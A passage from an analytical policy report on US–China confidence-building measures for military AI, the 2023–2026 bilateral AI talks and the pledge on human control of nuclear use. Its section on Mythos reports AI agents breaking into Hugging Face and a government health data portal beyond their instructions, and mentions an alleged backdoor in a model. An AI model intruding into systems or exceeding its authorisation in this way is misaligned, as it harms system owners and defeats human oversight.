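American experts have mostly proposed modest versions of the idea. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the official AI dialogue to remain an exchange of technical best practices and not become a negotiation. They would keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda. Joint technical work is even less likely. China-US Focus expects Washington to keep its controls on technology with military uses and to resist joint work for the same reason.

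### Notice of exercises

Kahl proposes that each military notify the other before peacetime exercises with drone swarms or other autonomous systems, and afterwards share what it learned about safety. Sun mentions advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. Sun's measures would require more disclosure, because notice of a deployment would reveal to a rival where real forces are operating, while an exercise ends after a few days.

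A rival can compare the announced date and place of an exercise with what its satellites and radar detect. Deciding which exercises require notice is harder. Militaries are putting AI into logistics, intelligence and planning, so a rule for every "AI-enabled" exercise could soon cover nearly all of them, and officers would stop reading the notices. Limiting the rule to swarms would exclude the decision-support software that mislabelled a fishing boat in the hypothetical crisis at sea. Negotiators would probably have to choose a visible threshold, such as 50 uncrewed vehicles operating together, and accept that it leaves out most software.

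Notices of drone exercises can also be abused. A military could announce an exercise to disguise preparations for an attack, or announce repeated exercises to keep others out of disputed waters. A country that receives a notice could use it to send ships to record the drones' radio signals. Notices can still be useful, but planners on both sides would also have to watch what the forces do.

### Rules and markings for uncrewed ships and aircraft

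The most developed idea in the CNAS paper is an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It would set rules for how uncrewed vehicles behave near other countries' forces, especially at sea and in the air. It could also provide for sharing information about deployments in disputed areas and for consultations between the two militaries. The agreement would have to be written down so that everyone knew what to expect, but it would not have to be legally binding.

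Horowitz and Scharre use the 1972 agreement and maritime prize law as models. Prize law, which began in the 12th century, governed how warships and privateers behaved in wartime, including which ships they could attack and how they had to treat the crews. Captains spent long periods out of contact with their governments, so they needed rules that worked without fresh orders, and an autonomous vessel that has lost its radio link similarly needs such rules.

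The best rules are self-enforcing: a country that breaks them harms itself. One candidate is a "shoot-second" rule, under which autonomous vehicles fire only if fired upon. A country could announce this rule on its own. If every country did the same, and the systems worked, no autonomous vehicle would start a fight. But the rule relies on the vehicle recognising an attack correctly, and if its sensors misidentify a flare as a missile, it will shoot first even though it is following its instructions.

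In the crisis at sea, the uncrewed vessel rammed the fishing boat without firing, so a shoot-second rule would have made no difference. A rule to stay 500 metres away from civilian boats might have prevented the collision, and state B could have seen a breach on radar. Neither rule would have stopped the destroyer's captain from shooting down the patrol aircraft, because his ship had a crew. An agreement about autonomous systems therefore needs accompanying rules for the people who respond to them.

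Some rules collapse because obeying them is too dangerous. In the First World War, prize law required submarines to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which exposed them to gunfire, so navies abandoned the rule. A rival can also exploit restraint by ramming or capturing a vehicle that it knows will not fire first. In 2016, China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea without a battle.

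This approach has drawn some interest in the Chinese military. Horowitz and Scharre cite a February 2020 article in which Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, recommended confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and pointed to the 1972 agreement. The article alone does not show that his superiors agreed.

Markings such as paint, lights, flags or a radio signal would tell other forces how much autonomy a vehicle has. Pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show another aircraft the missiles underneath. Unlike the missiles, an autonomy marking is only a claim, so a navy could mark a remotely controlled boat as autonomous, ram a rival with it and blame the software. Even an honest marking may confuse people. Operators have sometimes caused accidents by misunderstanding their own automated systems, and a foreign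 crew would know much less about those systems.

### Areas and targets off limits

Governments could keep autonomous vehicles out of places where an unexpected encounter would be especially dangerous, such as a demilitarised zone, an airliner route or waters that two countries claim. A breach would be fairly easy to see. But states are least willing to keep them out of disputed waters, because promising to do so may look like a concession on the claim. Horowitz and Scharre expect such zones to work best where both governments already acknowledge the dispute and have some arrangement for keeping their forces apart.

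In its first year, the Brookings–Tsinghua group discussed "AI-free zones" and putting certain targets and data off limits. Fu and Allen report that the group considered an agreement against corrupting another country's training data. Such tampering could make a weapon treat civilian objects as military ones, and the victim might not discover it until the weapon hit the wrong target.

Nuclear command networks are the most important systems to protect, because a defender may interpret an intrusion as the start of an attack. Kahl proposes that the United States and China promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications. This would add to their leaders' 2024 statement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. He also wants both governments to promise not to fake each other's official communications and to agree on ways to verify voice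 and text messages.

Under a pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear networks, a defender who detects an intruder may not be able to tell whether the intruder used AI, and an intrusion by human hackers would be just as alarming. A ban on all interference would be clearer, but intelligence agencies would have to stop operations they value. Nuclear and conventional forces also share equipment, so a country can't avoid its rival's nuclear networks unless it knows which ones they are, and a list of them would help anyone planning to attack.

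Horowitz and Scharre also consider banning nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, bombers and other launch vehicles that are designed to return. The ban would not affect missiles, which have never had crews. In 2021 they knew of no country that had deployed such a vehicle, so a ban would have required little sacrifice at that point. But Russian officials had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and a country that fears losing its leaders or its missiles in a first strike might value a weapon that can stay hidden at sea for months.

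### The China–Europe dialogues

Tsinghua CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held their four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. The second was online and used peacetime scenarios on land and at sea to look for possible measures. The third was in Seoul in September 2024. CISS (2024) lists two former researchers from China's National Defense University among the participants, but no serving officers.

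More than 30 scholars attended the fourth meeting, in Munich in February 2025, according to CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). International law specialists Li Qiang and Nehal Bhuta opened the session on confidence-building measures. The group looked for measures at each stage of a system's life, from design and deployment to use and incident handling. This approach covers problems that a rule for encounters at sea would miss, such as a training set with too few fishing boats.

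The experts also discussed a case in which an AI-enabled weapon causes unintended harm in a land conflict, and asked how to divide responsibility among the algorithm, its operators and the people who oversaw the decision. CISS's 2026 summary recommends a gradual approach in which countries would begin with technical faults such as bias and unreliability, try to correct misunderstandings about each other's technology, and exchange information so that they can respond quickly to incidents.

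These recommendations are much less specific than the American ones. They contain no trigger, deadline or responsible office, and the summary does not mention nuclear weapons. It does note that private companies develop much of the technology, which can weaken a state's direct control over it, a problem the American papers largely pass over. A defence ministry that has promised to use only tested software needs to know when its supplier changes that software.

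### Where the experts disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over whether confidence-building measures create trust or require it. Kahl seeks "no-regrets" steps that two governments that distrust each other could take now. In the same publication, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". She would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as AI safety principles, and asks both countries to specify which areas are closed to cooperation and then stop adding to them. Horowitz and Scharre concede that military talks are both most needed and most difficult when trust is low.

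Chinese authors also put more weight on political and legal limits. Sun wants major powers to agree on which military uses of AI are strictly forbidden, restrain the arms race, and eventually negotiate legal instruments through the United Nations and other forums. Horowitz and Scharre deliberately leave arms control out of their paper. Kahl supports measures that are more technical because he doubts that anyone could verify broader limits.

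The Chinese experts do not all agree. Qi thinks limited sharing of testing practices may be possible in the future, while Sun, in the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, would not rush into technical cooperation. Participants at a 2026 CISS seminar were still discussing whether confidence-building measures for military AI were feasible.

European views are harder to isolate because the China–Europe summary is a joint text. The summary gives more attention to accountability than the American papers, which focus on preventing accidents and stopping them from spreading. CISS reports that in Seoul, experts from both sides also held that AI weapons would not change the basic principles of the laws of war.

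### Openness and unequal candour

China's main objection to transparency, familiar from the earlier nuclear dialogue, is that openness favours the stronger side. For example, if an exchange about surveillance software helped China and the United States each find 20 of the other's warheads, China would have exposed about 3 per cent of its stockpile and the United States about half of 1 per cent. Sun makes a milder version of this objection in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writing that nuclear and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term.

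*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that countries have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces when they are confident they could retaliate after an attack. A demand for openness that made China less confident in its ability to retaliate could therefore encourage the risk-taking that the United States wants to prevent.

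Proponents usually respond to concerns about secrecy by proposing more limited measures. Militaries can describe their testing procedures without revealing results, or agree how far a drone must stay from a ship without revealing anything about missile launchers. Secrecy also has a drawback for the weaker side, since a rival that knows little may prepare for the worst and build more weapons.

The American objection to unverified promises is that a country which stopped developing a weapon because it trusted a code of conduct would be exposed if its rival cheated. Horowitz and Scharre think this risk is greater for democracies, because they often have strict internal procedures for complying with the agreements they sign.

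One proposed way to deal with the risk of cheating is to choose promises that a country would want to keep anyway. A government that, for its own safety, wants a person to make every nuclear launch decision loses little if another government breaks the same promise. The argument is less convincing for a promise not to break into nuclear command networks, because a country that secretly broke into its rival's network could gain a decisive advantage in a war, and the rival would have given up the same chance by keeping its promise.

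Rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft deal best with both objections, because they require little disclosure and the other side can see many of the breaches. This makes them a sensible place to start. But they do not cover decision-support software or cyber tools, and a radar track cannot show whether a dangerous turn was deliberate.

### What governments have adopted

Governments have adopted general principles and published some of their own policies. In 2019 China, the United States and 96 other countries agreed on guidelines for lethal autonomous weapons, according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US see risks AI systems can bring*. Under the guidelines, which are not legally binding, humans remain responsible for using these weapons, and states should test them fully before deployment.

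In February 2023 the US State Department issued its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which calls for military AI to comply with international law and operate within a responsible human chain of command. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* describes the guidelines as non-binding and says they recommend steps including legal reviews. More than 50 other governments support the declaration, but China-US Focus reports that China declined to sign.

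The United States and China later declined to join another declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China's statement promised to maintain "policy transparency" and to avoid an AI arms race. Policy transparency commits Beijing to explaining its principles, but not to describing how it tests weapons.

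The United States and China have come closest to these proposals with the 2024 statement on nuclear use and the September 2026 agreement to set up an incident channel. Neither government has announced a bilateral arrangement for exchanging military testing procedures, giving notice of drone exercises, marking autonomous vessels or keeping AI out of the other's nuclear command networks.

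## Official US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

Only governments can put such measures into force, but the US and Chinese governments have rarely met to discuss AI. In the three years from November 2023, they held two publicly recorded working sessions on AI, one in Geneva and one in New York. The other steps came from meetings between the two countries' presidents, who also had to make time for trade, Taiwan and many other issues.

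| Meeting | Who led | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Biden and Xi | Agreement to hold official talks |
| Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department officials; Chinese Foreign Ministry | No known agreement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Statement on human control over nuclear use |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start a new government dialogue |
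| New York, 20 September 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; Vice Premier He Lifeng | First session of the new dialogue, by China's account |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | Agreement on the dialogue, a further session and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Promise of "joint guardrails", by Trump's account |

### Woodside and Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the two countries recognised that month that they needed formal talks on the risks and opportunities of AI. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious at Woodside about wanting a channel between the capitals for AI emergencies.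 The agreement to set one up came almost three years after that meeting.

The officials met in Geneva six months later. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Sandia describes the outcomes of the bilateral talks as modest, and no agreement from the Geneva meeting is known.

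People who attended the talks blame Chinese suspicion. Four of them told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls, which Beijing regarded as another attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". A limit on the most advanced systems would constrain the leading country first, but it could also stop the follower from catching up, so a Chinese official who already believed Washington wanted to keep China behind would have had little reason to assume a safety proposal was made in good faith.

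Sullivan also thought the Chinese did not share the American preoccupation with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chinese companies were focused on using AI in factories and services, so a warning about losing control of a far more capable system sounded remote. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts that Beijing was so indifferent. He says Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that China trails because it lacks computing power, not because it has chosen a different goal. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes a stronger suspicion among Americans that China's talk of practical applications might hide a secret AGI programme.

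Ryan Hass, who called the meeting "shambolic," blames its failure on diplomacy. In the same Brookings podcast, he describes the meeting as "diplomatically unprepared" and says that both sides must settle the agenda before they meet again. The makeup of the delegations supports his view. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. They also write that it focused on military applications of AI, whereas the people who spoke to the Los Angeles Times remember a discussion of runaway systems and chips. These accounts may differ because the participants never agreed on what the meeting was about.

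China and the United States may have wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing treated them as part of a wider effort to steady the relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised forum for managing risk. By Beijing's standard, holding the meeting was already a partial success. The same article complicates this contrast by reporting that Chinese diplomats were in charge but had support from the science ministry, economic planning commission, internet regulator and industry ministry.

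A later Chinese account also blames politics, though it does not discuss Geneva in detail. In September 2026 Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who helps run the unofficial dialogue with Brookings, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing has consistently asked for substantive technical engagement instead of politicised discussion (Xiao, 2026). Her description is hard to reconcile with the American account of Geneva, in which Chinese officials moved the discussion from technical risks to trade restrictions. Beijing could answer that export controls themselves politicise a technical field.

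Each of these accounts has an obvious bias. Sullivan was responsible for the policy and has reason to blame the other side, and the newspaper names only one participant, an American. Better preparation would probably have prevented the confusion over the agenda, but it could not have removed the export controls, and a well-prepared Chinese delegation might have raised them more effectively.

Despite the bad meeting, the presidents agreed in Lima that November that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan calls the agreement "a breaking of the seal". It required no inspections, involved no sharing of technology and did not cover chips, so it avoided most of the issues that had divided the officials in Geneva.

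### The lapse under Trump

Sullivan says he told the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. He found their view of AI "far more laissez-faire" and saw little interest. According to Asia Society, neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department envoy's position continued after the change of government. China's lead office, by contrast, was a permanent department of its Foreign Ministry. Xiao points out that by September 2026 the two countries had gone more than two years without an official conversation about AI.

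The new administration had little reason to resume the talks, given opinion in Washington. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave "almost no support" to formal talks with China on AI governance, because they believed that the winner of the AI race would take everything and that the United States had to go faster. He said this in May 2026, as the White House was changing course.

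### Mythos and the return to talks

Mythos is an AI model that the American company Anthropic withheld from general release because it was so powerful. People in industry and government regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel before Trump's trip to China. Sullivan said the administration's attitude had changed within a few weeks.

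The alarm gave both governments a problem they could not solve by leading in AI. Even if the United States led, it might be unable to stop someone in China from building a similar model or stealing one. If a bank's computers failed, neither government could quickly tell whether the cause was a rival intelligence service, a criminal group or a program exceeding its instructions. The Chinese had another reason for concern. Remler says that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that leaders of Chinese laboratories had already admitted how short of computing power they were.

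The evidence that Mythos caused the change is good but incomplete. It consists of the timing and what officials told a newspaper, and the administration may have had other motives. Trump was about to make the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, and a new dialogue was an easy result to achieve on the trip. Mehta's remark also suggests that the change came from the White House rather than from a new consensus among policymakers.

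Later events kept the subject on the agenda. In June 2026 the administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security, according to Xiao. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped to contain them. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. These breaches, neither of which came from a Chinese military programme, showed American officials that a dangerous intrusion could begin by accident inside an American company.

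Chinese attitudes had also changed since Geneva, where the Chinese delegation had called the loss of control over AI an academic problem. Xi made AI safety one of four themes in his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, so an official who repeated the delegation's view would have been out of step with him. The chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, two leading Chinese AI companies, were also discussing AGI in public.

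### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Just before the meeting, a senior American official said that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI but had not decided on its form or level of formality. The two presidents agreed to launch talks between their governments on AI governance, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A comment from Fudan University (2026) credits the summit with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue.

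Hass thought the announcement was more significant than its brevity suggested. Trump and Xi already knew they would meet again in Washington in September. He argued on the Brookings podcast that by raising expectations in public, they had committed themselves to showing some progress by then. He expected cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure to be the most pressing subjects.

In July four people told Reuters that Bessent would lead the American side, according to the Washington Examiner. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the first session to settle little more than a few basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. In early September Xiao complained that Beijing had not publicly set out an agenda, so American proposals were shaping most of the discussion.

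### New York and Washington, September 2026

*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters report of 4 September, described the coming talks as the first of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. The talks in New York on Sunday 20 September were broader. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng for economic and trade consultations. The Chinese state news agency's report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026), has AI in the headline but covers it in only one sentence, at the end.

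Chinese authorities nevertheless count this as the first session of the dialogue. The Commerce Ministry said on 28 September that Bessent and He, who lead the two trade teams, would establish an AI dialogue within the existing trade consultations, and that they had already held its first session. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, which carries the statement, describes the session as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

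The economic officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent called the day as a whole "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). Neither side has published an agenda or a list of technical experts who attended, so outsiders cannot tell how much time the participants spent on AI.

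Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and China published its own list of eight points the next day. CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) gives the full list, in which AI is the seventh point.

| | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
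|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
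| Term for the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | No such point |

The texts agree on the substance but use different terms for AI. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to Berkowitz's Axios report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese text uses the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence throughout, and Xinhua's English report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), likewise keeps to the ordinary English term.

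The difference could matter when officials draft a precise text. Specialists normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses people in every intellectual field, and no such system is known to exist. The US government evidently uses the term more broadly. Still, many people would hesitate to call a program that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship super intelligence, though it is plainly AI. A text on military accidents would have to specify which systems it covers.

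The two dates for the next exchange are easier to reconcile. "By November" could strictly mean before the month began, while the Chinese text places the session in November. The Commerce Ministry's 28 September statement gives the clearest deadline, the end of November.

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, supported talks with other countries but wrote that they must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. China has long favoured a larger role for international rules, so the two governments may differ on where a successful dialogue would lead.

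### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Bessent described the dialogue's aims in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations shortly before the next summit. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said they were establishing a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, which suggests the channel was not yet working. Mint reports that he expected to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, and VOA also expected the next round around the time of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit there.

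Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of that summit. According to *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, from the Taiwanese newspaper group UDN, Trump's delegation included Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Bessent, Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Xi's included He Lifeng, Foreign Minister Wang Yi, the finance minister and the head of the economic planning commission. The two presidents also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen for separate talks that dealt with nuclear risks.

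*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026) is the official Chinese account of the meeting, published by Xinhua. In it, Xi calls for stronger communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. He mentions this last, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, migration and telephone fraud. Trump names "super intelligence" as a field for more cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. The Chinese term for super intelligence appears only in Trump's reported remarks, while Xi still speaks of artificial intelligence. Trump said the next day that Xi liked his term, but the Chinese account does not support this.

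The American account consists mostly of remarks to journalists. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, notes that the White House had not yet released a readout. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal guardrails but had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. On 20 November he announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or of when negotiations would take place. Bessent gave the most specific account that day, saying the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

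No report published by 21 November records the AI session that both governments had promised for that month, and neither the Chinese account of Shenzhen nor the American remarks mention one. This is some evidence that the session had not taken place, because China did announce the first meeting of another new body, the US–China Board of Trade, which came out of the same trade consultations. China's Commerce Ministry said on 19 November that the board had met by video six days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

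However, nine days remained before the end-of-November deadline, and officials can meet online at short notice or keep a meeting private. Bessent and He were in the same room in Shenzhen and could have discussed AI there, but a brief conversation would not be the exchange on testing that Bessent had described. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

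### A dialogue run by economic officials

The people in charge of the dialogue have changed since Geneva. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and the Foreign Ministry led for China. The Treasury and a Chinese vice premier who handles trade lead the dialogue in 2026. China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026) likewise places the first session within the economic and trade consultations.

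This arrangement has practical advantages. Bessent and He already meet regularly, know each other's methods and have direct access to their presidents. The Geneva delegations had no such routine when their agendas clashed. The Treasury also has a strong interest in preventing the attacks that Mythos made people fear, since banks are likely targets. Trade negotiators can discuss chips under a separate item on the same agenda, so China need not raise every complaint about export controls in the AI discussion. Whether the two teams divided the subjects this way in New York is unknown.

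The choice of leaders is a weakness for dialogue on military AI, because neither a Treasury secretary nor a vice premier for trade commands ships, writes the rules for drones or runs an early-warning centre. In the hypothetical crisis at sea, Bessent's staff could not have known that a destroyer's software had mislabelled a boat. The two military subjects known to be linked to the dialogue, human involvement in decisions and the handling of incidents, both depend on orders that only the armed forces can carry out.

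No published account of the dialogue describes a role for either military. Xinhua names no defence official at the New York or Shenzhen talks, and UDN names none at Shenzhen, though the lists for both meetings may be incomplete. The Treasury secretary told the public about the understanding on military decisions. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders. Because economic officials head the dialogue, it would need an agreed way to send such a message without going through the Treasury first.

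The two militaries have a separate track. Below the eight points of the Chinese text, CCTV News lists an agreement by the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. That item does not mention AI, and the point on AI does not mention the armed forces. If the officers who draft the memorandum chose to include uncrewed vessels and faulty software, people who give military orders would be dealing with the subject directly, but no one has announced a plan to include them.

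The present division of labour is defensible. The Geneva talks, which had a security-led American team and, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, a military focus, achieved nothing. China has often refused or suspended military talks, but its trade officials have kept meeting Bessent. Starting with criminals and runaway programs may build habits that the militaries can use later. Xiao recommends this order, starting with misuse by non-state groups. She also warns that companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority and handle the crises. Bringing in the armed forces would add authority but would not close the gap between authority and expertise.

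### Chips and the race for AI

The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips for training and running AI. After Shenzhen, Bessent called Nvidia's H200 a second-tier chip but said it was still the best that China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Washington imposes the controls because of the same military and economic competition that makes the talks necessary.

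The most direct evidence that the controls can undermine talks comes from Geneva, where participants remember the Chinese side changing the subject to the controls. The problem returned in the summer of 2026. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier, some people in Washington suspected that Chinese firms had copied the abilities of American models by training on their output. Xiao recounts that Bessent, who was about to lead the dialogue, then suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and that China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism". Meanwhile, a Chinese vulnerability database reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

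Xiao fears that such measures will prompt more of the same until they damage the dialogue. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions immediately before a session. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. According to HeadTopics, the rules took effect on the day of the meeting and require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

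Belief in an AI race hinders cooperation even without new rules. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this has a strong reason to hide its best models' test results, which an exchange on testing would require it to share. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in the same article, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. To Beijing, that can look like the trap Sullivan described. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

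Americans, in turn, fear that Beijing will use safety talks to loosen the controls. According to the Los Angeles Times, China has gained concessions in past talks by claiming to be behind, and Washington came to believe that earlier agreements on trade and cybersecurity had put American companies at a disadvantage. On that view, talks that link chips to safety are dangerous for the United States. Keeping the controls off the agenda, as MacCarthy and Schonander advise, would guard against this, but China would have to agree not to discuss the subject it raised in Geneva.

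Bessent told CNBC that competition has nothing to do with an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He has a point about that kind of promise, because keeping a person in charge of a launch decision requires no American chips and reveals no model's test results, and each side benefits from its own restraint. The Lima agreement, which the presidents reached while export controls were in force, also supports him. His argument is weaker for joint work on testing advanced models, where any useful detail could help a competitor. He himself says that American laboratories must stay ahead because this is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

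Recent events also partly support separation. The New York session took place after a summer of threats, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new chip rules. Xi's published remarks there did not mention chips. Edelman credits mutual interest with sustaining the unofficial dialogue, and it may sustain official talks too. But Trump did not treat the two issues as wholly separate. HeadTopics, citing American media reports, says he put off tougher chip limits before the trip, and quotes him telling reporters that one would not want to insult China just before arriving.

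Shenzhen was also an easy test, because two presidents with an hour and a long agenda can call for cooperation on AI without working out what it involves. Cooperation is harder when officials have to compare testing methods or decide which incidents to report. Six months after Biden and Xi reached their agreement at Woodside, their officials met in Geneva, and the conversation turned to export controls.

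## The commitment to human control over nuclear and military decisions

Governments have made the most progress on the narrow question of whether a machine may decide to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France took the first joint position in 2022. In a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions ...".

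"Employment" is the military term for use. The rest of the phrase is broad, because radar warnings, target lists and advisers' recommendations all inform a decision, and the officers who transmit a launch order help to execute it. The three governments therefore promised to involve people at every critical step, including those before and after a president or prime minister decides. The promise does not exclude AI from any step, so software may still sort radar signals if a person is involved. Each government judges for itself which actions are "critical". The promise is political and not legally binding.

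### China's refusal and the Lima statement

China was slower to make such a promise. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), the White House had disclosed that Beijing refused to commit to reserving nuclear decisions for humans. In the summer of 2024 Tarun Chhabra, who had helped lead the American delegation in Geneva that May, said autonomous systems should not get "near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and urged all countries to agree. That September, 60 of the 100 countries at a military AI summit in Seoul, but not China, adopted a non-binding text that repeated the central idea of the 2022 pledge.

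This reluctance is poor evidence that China wanted machines to launch its missiles. Experts told GZERO Media that China had signalled at the United Nations that nuclear weapons should never be used in war and that people should control powerful weapons systems, but had avoided direct official statements on the two subjects together. It had also long resisted nuclear arms talks with Washington. Jake Sullivan's remark that Chinese officials see American limits as a trap also suggests that distrust of Washington contributed to the reluctance. The broad wording may also have been an obstacle, because a promise about everything that "informs" a nuclear decision would cover early warning, where China might want to use AI.

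In Lima on 16 November 2024, less than ten weeks after the Seoul summit, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The White House also said the leaders had stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

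Little is known about how the two sides negotiated the sentence. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report that the Geneva talks are not believed to have touched on nuclear decision-making, so officials probably settled it later and through other channels. Beijing may have accepted the Lima sentence because it leaves out "informing and executing" and is therefore much narrower than the text China had turned down in Seoul. It was also an understanding between two presidents, whereas the Seoul text drew on a promise by three Western nuclear powers. The call for prudence matches China's own position paper on military AI, which suggests that Beijing had some influence on the result. These are inferences from the texts, and neither side has confirmed them.

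### What the Lima statement covers

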